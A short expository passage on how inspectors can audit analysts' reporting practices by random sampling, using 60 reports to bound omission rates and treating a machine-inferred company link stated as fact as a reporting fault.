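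Inspectors can also check how analysts reported a finding, even when nobody can check the finding itself. If an inspector draws 60 reports at random and every one gives the program's record and names the official who approved it, then probably no more than about 5 per cent of all such reports omit either detail, by the same arithmetic as for a test without errors. If instead one of the 60 states as fact a link between two companies that a machine inferred, the inspector has found a reporting fault, whether or not the companies were buying weapons.
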